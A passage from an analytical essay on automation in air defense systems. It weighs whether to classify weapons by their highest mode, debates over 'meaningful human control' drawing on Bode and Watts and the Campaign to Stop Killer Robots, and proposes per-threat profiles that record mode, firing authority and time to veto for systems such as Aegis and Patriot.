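A better argument for giving the whole weapon one level is that a regulator has to plan for its highest mode. A state that buys an air defense system gets all of its modes and can quickly change its policy on using them. Inspectors might establish that a system has an automatic mode, but they could hardly verify that every crew leaves it off. People are also most likely to use the highest mode in a war, when outside supervision is weakest. On this view, a ship's usual setting of 1 is almost irrelevant to that level.

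The argument for classifying a system by its highest mode is convincing for decisions that a government makes once, such as whether to develop, test or export a weapon. The American directive also defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do once activated. But the highest mode is a weak basis for rules about use. Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx can all fire without human authorization, so a limit set at that level would either ban weapons that many navies and armies rely on or permit them in every circumstance. To distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses, a regulator would have to consider details that the level omits, such as what the weapon is firing at and who is supervising it.

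Armed forces also have a practical reason to want common terms. Yamada and Schaefer (2025), in *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, argue that vendors call anything from an advanced autopilot to a fully independent system "autonomous", and that each American service follows its own technical frameworks. As a result, buyers cannot compare products, and systems from different services may be unable to communicate in a crisis. They warn that marketing will define the terms if the Pentagon does not. Both work for companies that sell such technology, Booz Allen and Shield AI, and disclose a commercial interest.

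Terms such as "manual" and "autonomous" have no single meaning in air defense. For a "manual" shot, sailors on an Aegis ship must work out the firing solution, while on Phalanx one person only has to accept a recommendation. "Autonomous" can mean that a battery has lost contact with headquarters. Officers from two services could use the same word in a joint operation and badly misunderstand each other.

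But Yamada and Schaefer argue for shared definitions and do not propose a numbered level for each weapon. They describe autonomy as layered and "always shaped by mission context", which is close to what critics of levels believe. Their model is the USB connector, which let computers and accessories from different makers work together. A USB standard specifies how devices connect but does not rate their quality or safety. A common vocabulary for operating modes could work similarly. Every force might agree, for instance, that "semi-automatic" means nothing launches until a human authorizes it, and still describe each system in as much detail as it needs.

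### Are these systems under meaningful human control?

The same difficulty affects a dispute over whether air defense systems are under "meaningful human control". The advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and it has become central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, but states have not agreed on a definition. Bode and Watts identify three elements in other groups' proposals: limits built into the weapon, such as the types of target it can attack; limits on where, when and for how long people use it; and the quality of human-machine interaction at the moment of decision.

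The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organizations that wants new international law on autonomous weapons. In 2020 it said, in answers to frequently asked questions quoted by Bode and Watts, that air defense systems such as Iron Dome and Phalanx "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". The Campaign's reasons were that these systems work within tight parameters in relatively controlled environments, that they target munitions instead of people, and that a human has an opportunity to override them. Its proposed treaty would still cover them, because it would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor data.

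Bode and Watts disagree, arguing that human control has become "meaningless" in some situations, in two senses: people cannot deliberate as fast as the systems work, and decades of handing tasks to machines have gradually reduced what "control" refers to. They consider the interaction between human and machine decisive, and argue that tight limits on targets and places cannot make up for an operator who cannot question the computer.

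The two sides are partly discussing different weapons. The Campaign named Iron Dome and Phalanx. Bode and Watts base their detailed case studies on accidents involving Aegis, Patriot, the Russian-made Buk that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the Russian-made Tor that shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020. All four can engage crewed aircraft as well as missiles. Evidence that people lost control of one of these systems near an airport does not refute a claim about a weapon that shoots at rockets, such as Iron Dome.

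The Campaign's reasons are more convincing for Iron Dome than for Phalanx. When Iron Dome fired at machine-gun bullets in 2018, the direct result was the loss of some interceptors. Phalanx is also supposed to target munitions, but its motion tests do not distinguish a missile from a jet on the same path, and the *Yugiri*'s gun hit a crewed aircraft. Operators may also have little real chance to override a gun that opens fire 12 seconds before impact.

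The main disagreement is about how demanding the standard for meaningful human control should be. Bode and Watts cite with approval the view that humans should deliberate about a target before each attack. No automatic mode can meet that standard, however good its crew, because it is designed to fire without waiting for deliberation. If a chance to override is enough, almost any automatic mode with a working stop button would pass. A captain who spends months writing and testing a doctrine statement has deliberated about a class of targets but not about the missile that the computer eventually shoots down. Someone who accepts that as meaningful control will side with the Campaign over Bode and Watts on the best-run Aegis ships.

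There is strong evidence that human control was poor in the accident cases, but much weaker evidence for the claim that it has eroded over time. The catalogue records new capabilities and software upgrades, but not how often crews used automatic modes in 1985 or 2020. The case studies are all of failures, and in the earliest, the *Vincennes*, people did much of the identification themselves. To show erosion, researchers would need records over many years of which mode was used and how much time operators had, including in engagements that went well.

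It would also help if both sides stopped judging a system as a whole. The Iron Dome officer who had time to telephone a superior about a slow drone exercised control by almost any definition. The same officer had much less control with three seconds to respond to a rocket, though the weapon and probably the mode were the same.

### A profile in place of a level

One alternative to a level is a short profile with five entries: the functions the machine performs, the threat class, the mode, who holds authority, and how long a human has to veto a shot. Each profile describes one threat class at one time. The table below gives profiles for two cases. The first is Scharre's example of a ship with aircraft under Auto SM and cruise missiles under Auto-Special, with the firing key at green. The second is a Patriot battery on April 2, 2003, just before the order that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

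| | Aegis, aircraft | Aegis, cruise missiles | Patriot, aircraft | Patriot, ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions the machine performs | Tracking and much of the preparation for a shot | Tracking, preparation and firing | Tracking, classification and ranking; firing only if in automatic | Tracking, classification, ranking and firing |
| Mode | Auto SM | Auto-Special | Not public, perhaps semi-automatic | Automatic |
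| Who can activate the mode | The captain, or the tactical action officer with a written order | The same | Console operators, under their unit's procedures | The same |
| Who authorizes each shot | The captain | Nobody | The Air Force, except in self-defense | Nobody |
| Time to veto | No limit, because nothing launches without a human action | A few seconds before launch, then the interceptor's flight | No limit if semi-automatic | 0 to 30 seconds before launch in the 1987 version, then the flight; the 2003 setting is not public |

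A scale that scored each system by its highest current setting would rate both Aegis and Patriot as automatic. The profile shows that the Aegis captain still decides about aircraft, and that a Patriot battery's console operators could activate a mode that on a ship needs the captain's approval. Anyone who needs a single number can take the profile's highest entry, though the rest of the profile cannot be recovered from it.

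The Patriot case also shows that the profile needs a sixth entry for anything that is blocking a launch, such as launcher status or the Aegis firing key. According to the last column, the battery should fire as soon as a ballistic missile appears, but it could not fire because its launchers were on standby. With the sixth entry, the battalion's tactical director could have seen both that the batteries were in automatic and that only the standby order was keeping them from firing.

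The profile would have been much less useful for the Tornado. If the crew authorized that shot, as the evidence suggests, the profile would have listed a human decision and about a minute to make it. Both entries look reassuring, but the profile would have omitted the criteria that led the system to label the aircraft a missile and the training that discouraged the crew from waiting. An entry for training might help, but a unit would probably fill it with hours completed or certificates earned, which are poor measures of whether operators can recognize a computer's mistake.

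Profiles also take far more work than levels. If an analyst divides the engagement into Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions and considers four threat classes, there are 16 combinations, each with a mode, an authority and a time to veto. That makes 48 entries for one system at one moment, not counting the entry for blocked launches. SIPRI's 56 air defense systems would need 2,688 entries instead of 56 levels. Many would be blank, since the Patriot columns above have gaps even after several official inquiries. Profiles are also harder to rank, because one system might give its operators more time while another requires a more senior person to activate automatic fire.

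Analysts could partly solve this by recording only a few standing profiles for each system, such as one for peacetime, one for high alert and one for a saturation attack. They could give the time to veto in broad bands: none, under 10 seconds, 10 to 60 seconds, or longer. This would lose some detail but would still distinguish a ship that keeps its automatic settings in reserve from a gun that runs in automatic mode every night.

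Armed forces would have good reason to keep even these profiles secret. An enemy who knew that a battery fired automatically at ballistic missiles but needed permission to shoot at aircraft could plan a raid around the slower response. Governments might share standing profiles confidentially with allies or inspectors, and release the actual settings only after an accident. A standing profile would still show only what a government intended, and the government could file a cautious one in peacetime and abandon it as soon as a war began. Inspectors could discover this only if the system had recorded its settings and the government let them read the record.
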